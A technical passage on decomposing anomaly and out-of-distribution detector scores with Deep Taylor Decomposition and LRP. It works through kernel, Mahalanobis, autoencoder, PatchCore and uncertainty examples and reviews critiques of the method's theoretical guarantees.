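| | Template $(0,0,0)$ | Template $(4,0,0)$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared distance | 10.25 | 18.25 | |
| $d_j$ | 5.125 | 9.125 | |
| $h_j$ | 5.818 | 9.818 | |
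| Share $p_j$ | 0.982 | 0.018 | 1 |
| $R_j = p_j o$ | 5.696 | 0.104 | 5.80 |
| $\Delta_j = p_j \min(o, d_j)$ | 5.033 | 0.104 | 5.14 |
| To $x_1$ | 0.491 | 0.051 | 0.54 |
| To $x_2$ | 4.419 | 0.051 | 4.47 |
| To $x_3$ | 0.123 | 0.001 | 0.12 |

The score is the soft minimum of 5.818 and 9.818, which is 5.80. The nearer template receives 98% of it. The input differs from that template by 1, 3 and 0.5, so the template's share is split in the ratio of the squared differences, 1 : 9 : 0.25. In total, the second variable receives 87% of the relevance.

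The three relevances add up to 5.14, which is 0.66 less than the score. The difference comes from the weights. With a weight of 0.5, the nearer template adds $-\log 0.5 = 0.69$ to its distance, and this constant doesn't depend on any variable. Even an input identical to the template $(0,0,0)$ would have a score of about 0.69. The second template's similarity lowers the constant slightly, to 0.675, and multiplying by the share of 0.982 gives the missing 0.66. The far template loses nothing, because its $d_j$ of 9.125 is above the score. In its case, the minimum in the formula prevents it from passing on more than its share of the score.

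In this example the loss is 11% of the score, but it can be much larger. With $m$ equally weighted templates, the score lies between the smallest $d_j$ and that distance plus $\log m$. With 1,000 templates, the constant can reach 6.9 for an input near just one of them, which is more than the entire score above. Inputs very close to a template lose the largest share of their score. In the small example, the input $(0.1, 0, 0)$ has a score of 0.70, of which the variables receive about 0.005.

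The loss reduces all three variables' relevance from a given template by the same factor, so their order within that template's contribution doesn't change. An operator who sees only a heatmap, without the total, will not notice the loss.

The example also makes a more basic problem visible. Ruff and colleagues warn that the equivalent network may not be unique, and that the explanation depends on which one a person picks. Here, both templates have the value 0 in the second and third variables. The score is therefore exactly

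$$o = \frac{x_2^2}{2} + \frac{x_3^2}{2} + (\text{a soft minimum that involves only } x_1)$$

This rewritten version is also a network, and it computes the same score for every input. Applying the same rules to it gives relevances of 0.51, 4.50 and 0.125, against 0.54, 4.47 and 0.124 before, with the same total of 5.14. The differences are tiny because only the far template's share of the relevance, less than 2%, can be misplaced. The rewritten version is arguably better, since setting $x_2$ to 0 lowers the score by exactly 4.5. But it is available only because the two templates happen to agree on two variables, which real templates rarely do. Kauffmann and colleagues' network works for any set of templates.

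### Inputs between two templates

The bright image with few edges from the earlier example, at $(4,0)$, is a harder case because it is equally far from the dark template at $(0,0)$ and the bright one at $(4,4)$.

With equal weights and $\sigma = 1$, both scaled distances are 8, and so is the score. Each template receives half of the score, which is 4. The input differs from the dark template only in brightness, so that template's 4 goes to brightness. It differs from the bright template only in edge amount, so the other 4 goes to edge amount. The relevances add up to the score and are equal for the two symmetrical variables.

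A method that compared the input with only its nearest template would explain two almost indistinguishable images very differently. It would attribute the whole score to brightness at a brightness of 3.9, and practically all of it to the edges at 4.1. With the soft minimum, the relevance of brightness falls from 4.6 to 3.3 and that of the edges rises from 3.1 to 4.8. This is still a considerable change for a small step in brightness, but it is continuous. Kauffmann and colleagues make the same criticism of expanding the whole score around a single root, because the root can jump from one cluster of normal data to another.

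However, this is also where the derivation is weakest. It treats the shares $p_j$ as constant while the input moves towards a template, but on the way from $(4,0)$ to the dark template, that template's share rises from 0.5 to almost 1. In the three-variable example, the nearer template's share only rises from 0.982 to 0.9997 on the corresponding path. The equal split at $(4,0)$ is sensible because of the symmetry, and would be even if the Taylor argument were wrong.

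### Relevance for what is missing

Squaring the difference in $(x_i - u_{ij})^2$ removes its sign, so a variable gets the same relevance whether it is present in the input and absent from the templates or the reverse. For example, if a photograph shows an aircraft panel missing a rivet, relevance falls on the bare metal where the rivet should be.

Gradient × input and the rules for ReLU networks that divide relevance in proportion to $x_i w_{ij}$ cannot do this, because they always assign zero relevance to an input of zero.

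Kauffmann and colleagues show the effect on text. They trained a one-class SVM on online comments that annotators had judged neutral, representing each comment as a list of zeros and ones marking which words it contains. For a sarcastic comment that opens with "Fantastic!" and then insults a moderator, the most relevant words in the comment were "fantastic" and "idiot". Words missing from the comment also received relevance, especially "the", "to", "and" and "of".

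For data of this kind, the squared distance to a template is the number of words on which the comment and template differ, and each of those words receives an equal share of the template's relevance. A word ranks high if many nearby templates differ from the comment on it. Hardly any neutral comments contain "fantastic", so nearly all templates differ from the comment on that word. Most neutral comments contain "the", so its absence also raises the comment's anomaly score. Kauffmann and colleagues point out that the high rank of "fantastic" doesn't show that the model detected irony, because the word is merely rare in neutral comments.

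Relevance assigned to absent features is faithful to the score, since their absence raised it. But it may puzzle an operator, who sees a blank region or an unused word marked as suspicious and cannot tell from the relevance whether the value was too high or too low.

### Why templates explain normality better

The same procedure explains poorly why the monitor accepted an input as normal. An input that coincides with a template has no differences to divide among the variables. It sits at the peak of the similarity function, which falls equally in every direction, so we can't say that one variable made the input normal and another didn't.

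To explain normality, Kauffmann and colleagues therefore return to the sum $g(x)$ and stop the decomposition at the templates. The first layer computes the weighted similarities $s_j = \alpha_j e^{-d_j}$, and the second adds them up. The only possible root is the point where all the similarities are zero, and expanding there gives each template a relevance of $s_j$. The result explains why an input is normal by listing the stored examples it resembles. Dividing each relevance by their total gives the same fractions $p_j$ that divide the anomaly score.

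For a highly abnormal input, the list of templates gives little information. The templates are all at similar distances from the input, so it hardly matters which is slightly nearer. The decomposition over input variables is more useful because it shows how far away the input is and in which direction.

### Other kernels and other detectors

The Gaussian kernel makes similarity fade very quickly. The t-Student kernel, $1/(a + \|x-u_j\|^q)$ with a positive constant $a$, fades much more slowly. It needs no logarithm, because a reciprocal is enough to make the score grow like a power of the distance. With $m$ templates, Kauffmann and colleagues use $o(x) = m/g(x)$, which is again a two-layer network:

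$$h_j = \frac{a + \|x-u_j\|^q}{\alpha_j}, \qquad o = \frac{m}{\sum_j 1/h_j}$$

The second layer is now the harmonic mean, which also gives the most weight to its smallest arguments. Scaling every $h_j$ by a factor scales the harmonic mean by the same factor, so this time the path to the root shrinks all the effective distances to zero together. The result is again $R_j = p_j o$, where $p_j$ is the template's share of the total similarity. Because the constant $a$ belongs to no input variable, each template passes on only the fraction $\|x-u_j\|^q / (a + \|x-u_j\|^q)$ of its relevance, split among the variables in proportion to their squared differences as before.

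The choice of kernel can change the explanation noticeably. With $q = 2$ and $a = 1$, the three-variable example has a score of 28.4, and the far template's share rises from 2% to 37%. That template differs from the input by 3 in the first variable, which now receives 25% of the distributed relevance instead of 11%. Doubling the bandwidth of the Gaussian kernel also raises the far template's share, to 27%. Both attributions are correct, because the two detectors depend on the variables to different degrees.

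Kernel density estimation fits the Gaussian form without any changes. It estimates how dense the training data are around $x$ by placing a Gaussian bump on each of the $n$ training points and averaging them. The negative logarithm of that average is the score of a one-class SVM in which every training point is a template with weight $1/n$. Ruff and colleagues write this score as a soft minimum, taken over the training points, of the scaled squared distance to $x$ plus $\log n$.

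*The Clever Hans Effect* drops the $\log n$, which leaves the ranking of inputs unchanged and removes the shortfall. Without the constant, the score can never exceed the smallest $d_j$, so every bowl has a root and the relevances add up to the score whenever it is positive. In the three-variable example, the score becomes 5.11, which is also the sum of the relevances. However, the score can now be negative, which violates the first of the two conditions. For example, an input that coincides with two identical training points has a score of about $-0.69$. A user therefore has to choose between a score that is never negative and relevances that always add up to it. Gaussian mixture models, which describe the data with a smaller number of fitted Gaussians, lead to a similar soft minimum.

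The same idea has since spread beyond anomaly detection. Samek and colleagues describe a version for k-means clustering. *Fast and Accurate Explanations of Distance-Based Classifiers by Uncovering Latent Explanatory Structures* (Bley, Kauffmann and colleagues, 2025) extends it to ordinary SVMs and nearest-neighbour classifiers, which choose between two classes. Each unit in their first layer takes the difference between the input's squared distances to two templates, one from each class. The term $\|x\|^2$ cancels, so the units are linear in $x$ rather than quadratic. A soft maximum over one class and a soft minimum over the other then give the decision.

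Bley and colleagues still treat the shares as locally constant, which they say is accurate when one pair of templates dominates, or when templates of the same class lie close together and the classes lie far apart. In the anomaly method, the bandwidth that defines the detector also determines how narrowly relevance concentrates on the nearest templates. Their version has a separate parameter for this, which the user can set without changing the classifier. This makes the explanation easier to tune, but it also means the user must choose a value that the model does not determine.

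## Decomposing scores computed inside a deep network

A one-class SVM compares the input itself with its templates, but most current monitors compare a network's internal features. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a monitor that records how a language model's internal state changes from each layer to the next at the last token of the prompt. In each layer, it measures how many standard deviations each dimension of that change lies from its normal mean, then combines the layers' distances into one score. A layer's squared distance is a sum over dimensions, so it is easy to divide among them. But Llama-3-8B has 4,096 dimensions per layer, and an operator can do little with a list of unusual ones. The explanation therefore has to propagate the relevance back through the network to the words of the prompt or the pixels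 of an image.

*The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* describes detectors as having up to three stages. A network extracts features, the detector measures their distances to templates, and a pooling function combines the distances. DTD goes through the stages in reverse. The paper covers the first three detectors in this table, and the other two fit the same scheme.

| Detector | Features | Distance to | Pooling |
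|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel density estimation | none | training points | soft minimum |
| Autoencoder | none | reconstruction | none |
| Deep one-class | network | origin of the feature space | none |
| Mahalanobis | network | class means | minimum over classes |
| PatchCore | network, for each image patch | stored patches | minimum over stored patches, then maximum over image patches |

If a monitor averages the scores of several detectors, the average is one more pooling layer, and each detector receives relevance in proportion to its score.

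### A deep one-class detector, layer by layer

A deep one-class detector scores an input by the squared length of its feature vector, which should be short for normal inputs. For photographs of industrial products, the paper takes 4,096 features from VGG-16, just below the classification layer, and adds a linear whitening layer. Whitening rescales and mixes the features so that they become uncorrelated and equally variable on normal data. (The tuning of this layer used a validation set with some abnormal images, so the detector did not learn from normal data alone.)

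Let $a_j$ be the features that enter the whitening layer, $w_{jk}$ its weights, and $y_k = \sum_j a_j w_{jk}$ its outputs. The score is $\sum_k y_k^2$, so the first step involves no choice and assigns each output its own term, $R_k = y_k^2$.

The second step is harder. The rules for linear units suppose that a unit's relevance is proportional to its output, but here it is proportional to the square. As with the squared distances of the one-class SVM, a first-order expansion at the root would yield nothing. The paper's appendix therefore cuts the square into thin slices:

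$$y_k^2 = \int_0^\infty 2\max(0,\ |y_k| - \tau)\, d\tau$$

Each slice is a ReLU that switches on once $|y_k|$ exceeds $\tau$. It has a root on the straight line from the features to the origin, and every slice divides its relevance among the features in the same proportions. Summed over all the slices, output $k$ passes feature $j$ the amount

$$\frac{a_j w_{jk}}{y_k} \cdot y_k^2 = a_j w_{jk} y_k$$

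Feature $j$ receives a total relevance of $R_j = a_j c_j$, where $c_j = \sum_k w_{jk} y_k$. The ordinary LRP rules require this form, and the $\gamma$-rule propagates the relevance down through the network to the pixels.

Suppose the feature extractor is the small network from earlier, with inputs of 1 and 3 and two units with activations of 5 and 2. Suppose also that the added linear layer computes $y_1 = a_1 - a_2 = 3$ and $y_2 = a_2 = 2$. The score is $9 + 4 = 13$. The first output passes 15 to the first unit and −6 to the second, and the second output passes its 4 to the second unit. The units therefore have relevances of 15 and −2. Under the $z^+$-rule, the first unit divides its 15 evenly between the inputs, and the second passes its −2 to $x_2$. The inputs receive 7.5 and 5.5, which add up to 13.

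The last step again treats a factor as constant when it isn't. In this example, $c_1$ is 3 at the input but would be −2 if $a_1$ fell to zero. The defense in the appendix is the dilution argument, which is more plausible with 4,096 features than with two. However, the rules for the lower layers may also be insensitive to what the deeper layers compute.

### Mahalanobis scores and correlated features

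A Mahalanobis score measures the distance to a class mean $\mu$ instead of the origin. If $\delta = a - \mu$ is the deviation of the features from this mean, the score is $\delta^\top \Sigma^{-1} \delta$, again the squared length of a whitened vector. With several classes, taking the minimum score over them passes all relevance to the nearest class, while a soft minimum would divide it among the classes.

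Many different whitening layers produce the same score, because rotating the whitened vector doesn't change its length. In the previous section, different networks for the same score could produce different explanations. Here they can't, as long as the relevance stops at the features. Applying the whitening rule to $\delta$ gives

$$R_j = \delta_j \sum_k \omega_{jk} \delta_k$$

where $\omega_{jk}$ are the entries of $\Sigma^{-1}$, and the whitening weights have dropped out. Mayrhofer and Filzmoser (2022), in *Multivariate outlier explanations using Shapley values and Mahalanobis distances*, arrived at the same formula from game theory. The Shapley value of a feature is the average change in the score when that feature moves from its mean to its actual value, over all orders in which the features could move. In general this takes exponentially many evaluations, but they proved that for the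 squared Mahalanobis distance it reduces to the formula above. *Explainable Outlier Detection for Multivariate Functional Data* (2026) extends the split to curves, so that each variable receives a relevance for each point in time.

Two neighbouring temperature sensors make a good test. Both readings have mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.9. The table compares the formula with a variant that fills in a sensor's value differently.

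| Deviation | Score | Formula: sensor one | Formula: sensor two | Variant: sensor one | Variant: sensor two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 5.26 | 5.26 | 0 | 3.13 | 2.13 |
| (2, 1) | 7.37 | 11.58 | −4.21 | 5.18 | 2.18 |

In the first row, neither reading is unusual by itself. But when sensor one reads 1, sensor two should read about 0.9, with a standard deviation of 0.44, so its reading of 0 is two standard deviations too low. If the room did warm up, sensor two is stuck, and the attribution puts all the relevance on the healthy sensor. This happens because the formula compares each sensor with its own mean, and sensor two is exactly at its mean. The attribution also doesn't show that raising sensor two's reading to 0.9 would lower the score from 5.26 to 1.00.

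The 5.26 is a sign that sensor one has stopped agreeing with the sensors that normally move with it. The operator should check those other sensors next, including any with zero relevance. The operator cannot tell from the score whether the fault lies in sensor one or in the others, because a false reading from sensor one would produce the same numbers.

In the second row, the sensors' own terms in the score are 21.05 and 5.26, and a joint term of −18.95 partly offsets them. The formula divides the joint term equally, which leaves relevances of 11.58 for sensor one and −4.21 for sensor two. The negative relevance means that sensor two's rise made sensor one's high reading less surprising, since the score would be 21.05 if sensor two had stayed at 0. It doesn't mean that sensor two is working, because with sensor one at 2, sensor two should read 1.8, and its reading of 1 is still 1.8 standard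 deviations too low. Quoting sensor one's relevance as a percentage makes no sense here, since it would be 157% of the score.

The variant in the last two columns replaces a sensor that has not yet moved with its expected value given the other sensor, rather than with its mean. Sensor two then receives a positive share in both rows, which is closer to what an operator would want. Mayrhofer and Filzmoser considered this option but rejected it because it needs assumptions about the distribution and may require a lot of computation with many variables. They also argue that replacing variables with their means is equivalent to scoring the remaining variables alone, but that isn't true here, where sensor one alone would score 1, not 5.26. To estimate what a reading should have been, they combine the relevances with a separate method that estimates the expected value of each suspicious cell.

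In a deep monitor, the correlated features are hidden units rather than named sensors. Their positive and negative relevances propagate down through the network and may cancel in the same pixels. The correlations also determine what the monitor can detect, since a deviation of (1, 1) scores only 1.05 while one of (1, −1) scores 20. Anthony and colleagues connect this weighting to abnormalities that such monitors miss.

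### Features that should have been active

The mean also causes a difficulty in the layers below the features. The rules for these layers require a unit's relevance to be its activation times a factor. *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* requires the deep one-class score's template to be the origin, so that score meets the condition. A Mahalanobis monitor generally doesn't, because its mean is usually not at the origin.

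Suppose a single feature has a mean of 3 and a variance of 1 on normal data. If its activation is 6, the score is $(6-3)^2 = 9$. If the −3 is treated as a bias, the feature receives a relevance of 18 and the bias receives −9. If the activation is 0, the score is again 9, but the feature receives nothing and the bias receives all 9. The monitor flags the input because a feature that is usually present is missing, but the heatmap is blank because that feature has no relevance to pass back to the input.

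With distances in pixel space, relevance could fall on the bare metal where a rivet was missing. When a feature-space score is explained in this way, the gap receives relevance only if it activates some other unit. An operator who sees a high score and an almost empty heatmap should therefore consider whether something is absent. Displaying the bias's share next to the heatmap would help.

### Autoencoders and the reconstruction that stands still

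For an autoencoder, the template is the reconstruction $r(x)$. *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* treats it as a constant, and the decomposition is then finished in one step:

$$R_i = (x_i - r_i(x))^2$$

This is the ordinary map of squared residuals, which adds up to the score exactly and requires no extra computation. It is also currently used under other names. *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (2026) measures a prediction's uncertainty by reconstruction error and explains it by each feature's own error. A variant discounts the errors by the features' attributions for the prediction.

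But the reconstruction also depends on the input, because every pixel passes through the encoder and can change how the network rebuilds all the others. Suppose the normal data have two variables that are always nearly equal, and the autoencoder compresses them to one number. One network might keep the first variable and output it twice, so that $r(x) = (x_1, x_1)$. Another might keep the second, so that $r(x) = (x_2, x_2)$. Both rebuild normal data well, and both have the score $(x_1 - x_2)^2$ for every input. For the input $(3, 0)$, the first network's residuals are 0 and −3, so all 9 units of relevance go to the second variable, while the second network assigns all 9 to the first.

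The two detectors compute the same function, but their attributions are exact opposites. If the first variable is faulty, the first network reproduces the fault perfectly and reconstructs the healthy variable incorrectly. Similarly, an autoencoder can reproduce a defect in a photograph while distorting its surroundings, so the heatmap highlights the area next to the defect.

The residual map was nevertheless the most faithful of the six explanations that Elrashid and colleagues tested on wood-planer sounds. The test favours this map because replacing the highlighted segments with their reconstruction removes exactly their residuals, provided the rest of the reconstruction doesn't change, which is a simplification the map also relies on.

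### Nearest neighbours and PatchCore

Explaining a nearest-neighbour score in pixel space requires only the soft-minimum rule and the squared differences from the previous section. In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) explain such a detector, D2Neighbors. They set its soft minimum so that the effective number of neighbours averages a quarter of the training set, which means the explanation compares the input with a broad average of normal images rather than with its closest match. Some monitors instead use the distance to the $k$-th neighbour, where a hard rule would give all relevance to that neighbour. For nearest-neighbour classifiers, Bley and colleagues spread the relevance evenly over a band of neighbours around the decisive one, and a monitor could do the same.

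PatchCore, a widely used detector for factory inspection, works on features of image patches. It stores patch features from normal images in a memory bank, measures each new patch's distance to its nearest stored patch, and takes the largest of these distances:

$$o(x) = \max_k \min_j \|\phi_k(x) - u_j\|$$

Here $\phi_k(x)$ are the features of patch $k$ and $u_j$ are the stored features. PatchCore already produces a heatmap, which *Towards Total Recall in Industrial Anomaly Detection* (2021) describes as the patch scores placed at the patches' positions and enlarged to the size of the image.

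That map does not decompose the image's score. Suppose three patches have distances of 9.0, 8.8 and 1.0. The map shows two bright patches, but the score is the largest distance, 9.0, so DTD would assign all of it to the first patch. A soft maximum would divide the score between the two. With DTD's result, an operator might overlook the second patch, even though repairing the first would lower the score only to 8.8. The decomposition identifies the patch that set the score, but the map is the better guide to where the faults may be. The full version of PatchCore also raises the score if the nearest stored patch is itself rare. This adjustment depends on the memory bank as well as the image, and a simple decomposition would treat it as a constant factor.

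Explaining the score at the pixel level would require propagating the winning patch's relevance back through the distance and then the network. This could locate the cause more precisely than the enlarged map, because patch features respond to an area larger than the patch. However, inactive features are again a problem, because the stored patches are not at the origin. *Mahalanobis PatchCore* (2026) adds a whitening layer before the distances, which also introduces the negative relevances of correlated features. Kauffmann and colleagues write PatchCore's score in the form above but apply LRP only to D2Neighbors.

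### Low confidence and disagreeing networks

Confidence scores do not compare the input with a template, but some still have a pooling layer. The energy score, $-\log \sum_c \exp f_c(x)$, is a soft minimum of the values $-f_c$, so each class receives a share of the score equal to its predicted probability. Decomposing the score further, from classes to pixels, is less useful because it shows the evidence for each class $c$ with its sign reversed. The monitor flagged the input because this evidence was weak, and no particular pixel contains the missing evidence.

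Other monitors run several networks and use the variance of their predictions as the score. A cheaper version, Monte Carlo dropout, runs one network several times with randomly chosen units switched off. Bley, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty by Exposing Second-Order Effects*, explain this variance in two steps. They first explain each network's prediction separately, for example with LRP. Then they compute how the relevances vary together across the networks:

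$$R_{ij} = \mathrm{Cov}_m\big(R_i^{(m)},\ R_j^{(m)}\big)$$

Here $R_i^{(m)}$ is the relevance of variable $i$ for network $m$. The method is called CovLRP when LRP is the first step. If each explanation sums to its network's prediction, the entries of the matrix sum to the variance. The diagonal entries give each variable's individual contribution, and the off-diagonal entries give the joint contributions of pairs.

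Suppose two networks predict 4 and 2, with a variance of 1. The two inputs have relevances of 3 and 1 in the first network, and 1 and 1 in the second. The networks disagree only about the first input, and CovLRP assigns that input the whole variance. Plain LRP, applied to the variance, starts each network's backward pass with its squared deviation from the mean prediction and splits that amount between the inputs in the same proportions as the prediction. Averaged over the two networks, the first input receives 0.625 and the second 0.375, although both networks treat the second input identically.

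A first-order method has difficulty here because the variance is a sum of squares, so its gradient is zero at its roots, as with a squared distance. But the second-order terms of a variance also include products of different variables.

To turn the matrix into a heatmap, Bley and colleagues either keep the diagonal or sum each row, which splits each joint contribution equally between its two variables. The diagonal is simpler but doesn't conserve the score. For example, if the two networks had relevances of (3, 1) and (1, 3), both would predict 4, so the variance would be zero. The row sums would also be zero, but the diagonal would assign 1 to each input.

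They tested the method on seven regression datasets, with ensembles of ten networks. For the 100 test inputs with the highest variance, they replaced the variables with plausible values, in order of relevance, and tracked how quickly the variance fell. The table gives the average area under the resulting curve, where lower is better.

| Explanation of the variance | Ensemble | Monte Carlo dropout |
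|---|---|---|
| CovLRP, diagonal | 0.269 | 0.354 |
| CovLRP, row sums | 0.284 | 0.382 |
| Plain LRP | 0.288 | 0.398 |
| Sampled Shapley values | 0.303 | 0.438 |
| Gradient × input | 0.338 | 0.432 |
| Covariance of gradient × input, row sums | 0.343 | 0.434 |
| Gradient alone | 0.482 | 0.510 |

CovLRP with the diagonal has the best averages, though sampled Shapley values beat it for the ensemble on one dataset. Its lead over plain LRP is modest. Gradient × input and its covariance version with row sums perform almost identically. In ReLU networks without biases they must, because one is exactly twice the other. Much of the improvement therefore seems to come from leaving out the joint contributions. Bley and colleagues suggest that these are hard to assign to single variables and become unreliable as the test changes the input.

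Joint contributions can still be what the user needs. In a second study, ten networks predicted German electricity prices during a storm in February 2020. Strong joint contributions, which the diagonal alone would not have shown, linked high renewable production with low demand around midnight. This link led Bley and colleagues to identify the difference between demand and renewable production as a main driver of the uncertainty.

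The experiment closest to OOD monitoring used photographs of faces. Bley and colleagues trained five networks to distinguish men from women after removing every photograph with eyeglasses from the training data. On new faces with glasses, CovLRP attributed much of the networks' disagreement to the glasses. It attributed much less to them after the networks were trained further on the omitted photographs. However, Bley and colleagues evaluated the 100 images whose uncertainty had fallen most after that training, which favours a clear result.

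In *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story*, Schiller, Chiaburu and colleagues (2026) obtained mixed results with the diagonal version and Monte Carlo dropout. When they set one variable at a time in a table of wine measurements to four standard deviations above its mean, its rank in the attribution usually improved, as it should. But when they inverted the colours of small patches in images of handwritten digits, the patches fell in rank on average. This happened with all four explanation methods they combined with the covariance, and most strongly with LRP. Networks can also give the same prediction for an input that none of them was trained on, which leaves no variance to explain.

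The method applies only to scores that are variances. For entropy, another common measure of uncertainty, *A Hierarchy of Entropy-Shapley Games for Multivariate Predictive Uncertainty* (2026) uses Shapley values instead.

### Vision transformers and language models

Very little published work applies LRP to the OOD score of a vision transformer or a language model, although the necessary techniques exist. *What Does Animal Re-Identification Learn?* (2026) starts from a vector in the feature space of DINOv3, a vision transformer, and uses AttnLRP to propagate relevance back to the image. A version that treats the attention weights as constants conserved relevance substantially better than one that divides relevance evenly. The paper also measures pixels relative to the image's mean colour, because black pixels would otherwise always receive zero relevance. A Mahalanobis monitor on the same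 features could use the same backward pass with a different starting vector, although its mean would cause the difficulty described above.

The propagation rules are still changing. *Revisiting LRP* (2025) adds relevance for positional encodings, the part of a transformer's input that records each patch or word's position. On images, heatmaps built from positional relevance alone looked about as good as AttnLRP's, but they covered whole objects while AttnLRP's highlighted a few patches. An explanation of an OOD score would also depend on whether the rules include positional relevance.

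Some methods use relevance to compute the OOD score rather than to explain it. *NERO* (Chhetri, Korhonen and colleagues, 2025) calculates the relevance of each late-layer feature to the classifier's output and compares the resulting pattern with the average pattern for each known class. On endoscopy images with the vision transformer DeiT, its score reached an AUROC of 92.7%, against 94.5% for a Mahalanobis score, but it raised fewer false alarms at the usual threshold. Its heatmaps show where in the image the features that matter for a known class respond, but they do not decompose the OOD score. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025) similarly gives detectors estimates of how much each internal activation affects a language model's answer.

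Jin, Tang and Zhu (2026), in *Semantic-Deviation-Anchored Multi-Branch Fusion for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection and Localization*, explain a transformer's anomaly score without LRP. Their monitor checks photographs of coal on a conveyor belt for wood, metal and other debris. It fits a Gaussian distribution to the global features that DINOv2, another vision transformer, computes for normal photographs, and uses the distance from that distribution as its main score. To locate the debris, they estimate how much each patch contributes to the score from the effect of removing it, using a formula that avoids rerunning the network for every patch.

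## Whether the Taylor argument guarantees a faithful attribution

DTD's reputation rests partly on its derivation. Sixt and Landgraf quote a 2022 overview that describes LRP as trustworthy because of its theoretical underpinning. They examined whether the derivation justifies that trust and concluded that it doesn't.

### Roots outside the input's linear region

A ReLU network is piecewise linear. The output is a linear function of the input as long as no unit switches on or off, and the inputs that can be reached from $x$ without such a switch form its linear region. *Deep Taylor Decomposition of Neural Networks*, an early workshop paper on the method, starts from the simplest case, a single unit that is linear wherever it is active. A first-order expansion is exact if the root lies in the same region as the input. If the root lies outside that region, the gradient there can be completely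 different, and nothing limits the error.

Sixt and Landgraf prove that this condition also applies to layer-by-layer expansion. Each layer's root must lie in the linear region of the rest of the network, from that layer up to the output. But DTD's rules find each root from one unit's weights and inputs, without checking any other unit.

The small network from earlier, with inputs of 1 and 3 and activations of 5 and 2, shows how this can go wrong. Suppose that a third unit, instead of adding the two activations, computes

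$$y = \max(0,\ a_1 - 2a_2) = 1$$

The $z^+$-rule ignores the negative weight and passes the full relevance of 1 to the first unit, which splits it evenly, so each input receives 0.5. But near this input $y = 5x_1 - x_2 - 1$, so increasing $x_2$ lowers the output, and setting $x_2$ to zero would raise it from 1 to 2. The relevances still sum to 1, even though half of the total goes to an input that lowers the output. The rule's root for the first unit is $(\tfrac16, \tfrac12)$, but the third unit switches off before the straight path reaches it, at $(\tfrac12, \tfrac32)$.

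Sixt and Landgraf tested how often roots fall outside the right region. They computed DTD's roots for 1,000 random inputs to a three-layer network with ten inputs, ten units per layer, random weights and no positive biases. If a root is in the right region, the network has the same gradient there as at the input. With the $\gamma$-rule at $\gamma = 1$, the gradients matched for 38.7% of the roots, and none of the four rules tested reached the 100% that the theory requires. For 13.85% of the $\gamma$-rule's roots, the network's output was exactly the same as for the original input, so the difference between input and root explains nothing about the output.

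Equal gradients are necessary but not sufficient for a root to lie in the same linear region as the input, so the true share may be even lower. The result refutes a general guarantee, but because the network was untrained, it gives little evidence of how often roots fall outside the region in a trained network. Sixt and Landgraf expect deeper networks to do worse, because the number of regions can grow exponentially with depth.

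### Fixed roots and moving roots

Suppose that every root does lie in the right region. If the roots also stay put when a layer's input changes slightly, the whole recursion collapses to

$$R_i = \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\,(x_i - \tilde x_i)$$

If the root is fixed within each region, DTD reduces to the single Taylor expansion of the whole network that it was meant to replace. With a root at zero, this expansion is gradient × input, so the attribution again contains the gradient's noise. Fixed roots would be a natural choice because a program would need to search for only one root per region.

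The formula also does not specify which root to use. In the three-unit example, either lowering $x_1$ to 0.8 or raising $x_2$ to 4 brings the output to zero. Both expansions are exact, but the first assigns all the relevance, 1, to $x_1$ and the second assigns it all to $x_2$.

The $w^2$-, $z^+$- and $\gamma$-rules use roots that move with the input. The relevance that reaches the layer below then depends on how they move. For one unit with activation $a$, slope $g$ and root $\tilde a(a)$,

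$$R = g\,\big(a - \tilde a(a)\big), \qquad \frac{dR}{da} = g\,\big(1 - \tilde a'(a)\big)$$

The expansion one layer down uses this second quantity. It equals $g$ if the root stays fixed as the activation changes, half of $g$ if the root moves half as fast as the activation, and $-g$ if it moves twice as fast. DTD restricts where a root may lie but not how it may move, so one can justify any explanation by choosing the movement. Sixt and Landgraf contrast this with Shapley values, which are the only attribution that satisfies a set of four axioms. DTD has no comparable uniqueness result.

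Choosing a rule fixes the attribution. The rule may be good for reasons that the Taylor derivation does not supply, but the derivation can't count as evidence that it is good. Sixt (2024) repeats this verdict in a doctoral thesis, while *AttnLRP* (2024) still presents its transformer rules as an extension within the DTD framework.

### Heatmaps that ignore the deeper layers

*When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2019) had already given evidence against one rule, the $z^+$-rule. Sixt and colleagues used it on VGG-16 to explain two outputs for the same photograph, "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel", and after normalisation the two heatmaps were practically identical. They then replaced the network's weights with random ones layer by layer, starting at the output, a check that Adebayo and colleagues had introduced in 2018. The heatmaps hardly changed, even with random weights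 in some of the convolutional layers.

This happens because the $z^+$-rule assigns only positive shares. Each layer therefore averages the relevance it receives, and repeated averaging removes differences. Suppose every layer has two units. The first passes 70% of its relevance to the first unit below and 30% to the second, while the second passes 40% to the first unit below and 60% to the second. The table shows how much relevance reaches the first unit, depending on which unit it started from.

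| Layers passed | All relevance starts on unit 1 | All relevance starts on unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 40% |
| 2 | 61% | 52% |
| 3 | 58.3% | 55.6% |
| 5 | 57.2% | 57.0% |

After five layers the starting point hardly matters. In matrix terms, each layer multiplies the relevance by a matrix without negative entries, and Sixt and colleagues prove that under mild conditions a long product of such matrices approaches a matrix of rank one, $C = c\,d^\top$. For any vector of relevances $v$ at the top,

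$$Cv = (d^\top v)\, c$$

The pattern $c$ is always the same, and $v$ only changes its scale, which normalising the heatmap removes.

To measure this in real networks, they replaced the relevance in a late layer with random numbers, propagated two such random vectors back and compared their directions using cosine similarity, which is 1 when the directions are identical. Nearly every modified backward rule they tested reached at least 0.99, and the $z^+$-rule exceeded 0.999999 on a network with only six layers. One exception was DeepLIFT, a method that compares activations with those for a reference input and lets positive and negative relevance influence each other. When they removed that interaction, the directions converged for DeepLIFT too, which suggests that negative contributions preserve information from the deeper layers.

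*Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation* (2018) had already reported the symptom on AlexNet, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet, using the rules that DTD recommends. The heatmaps marked the same foreground objects whichever class they were supposed to explain. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) interprets such heatmaps more charitably, arguing that they represent the input information a network uses rather than a score for each input.

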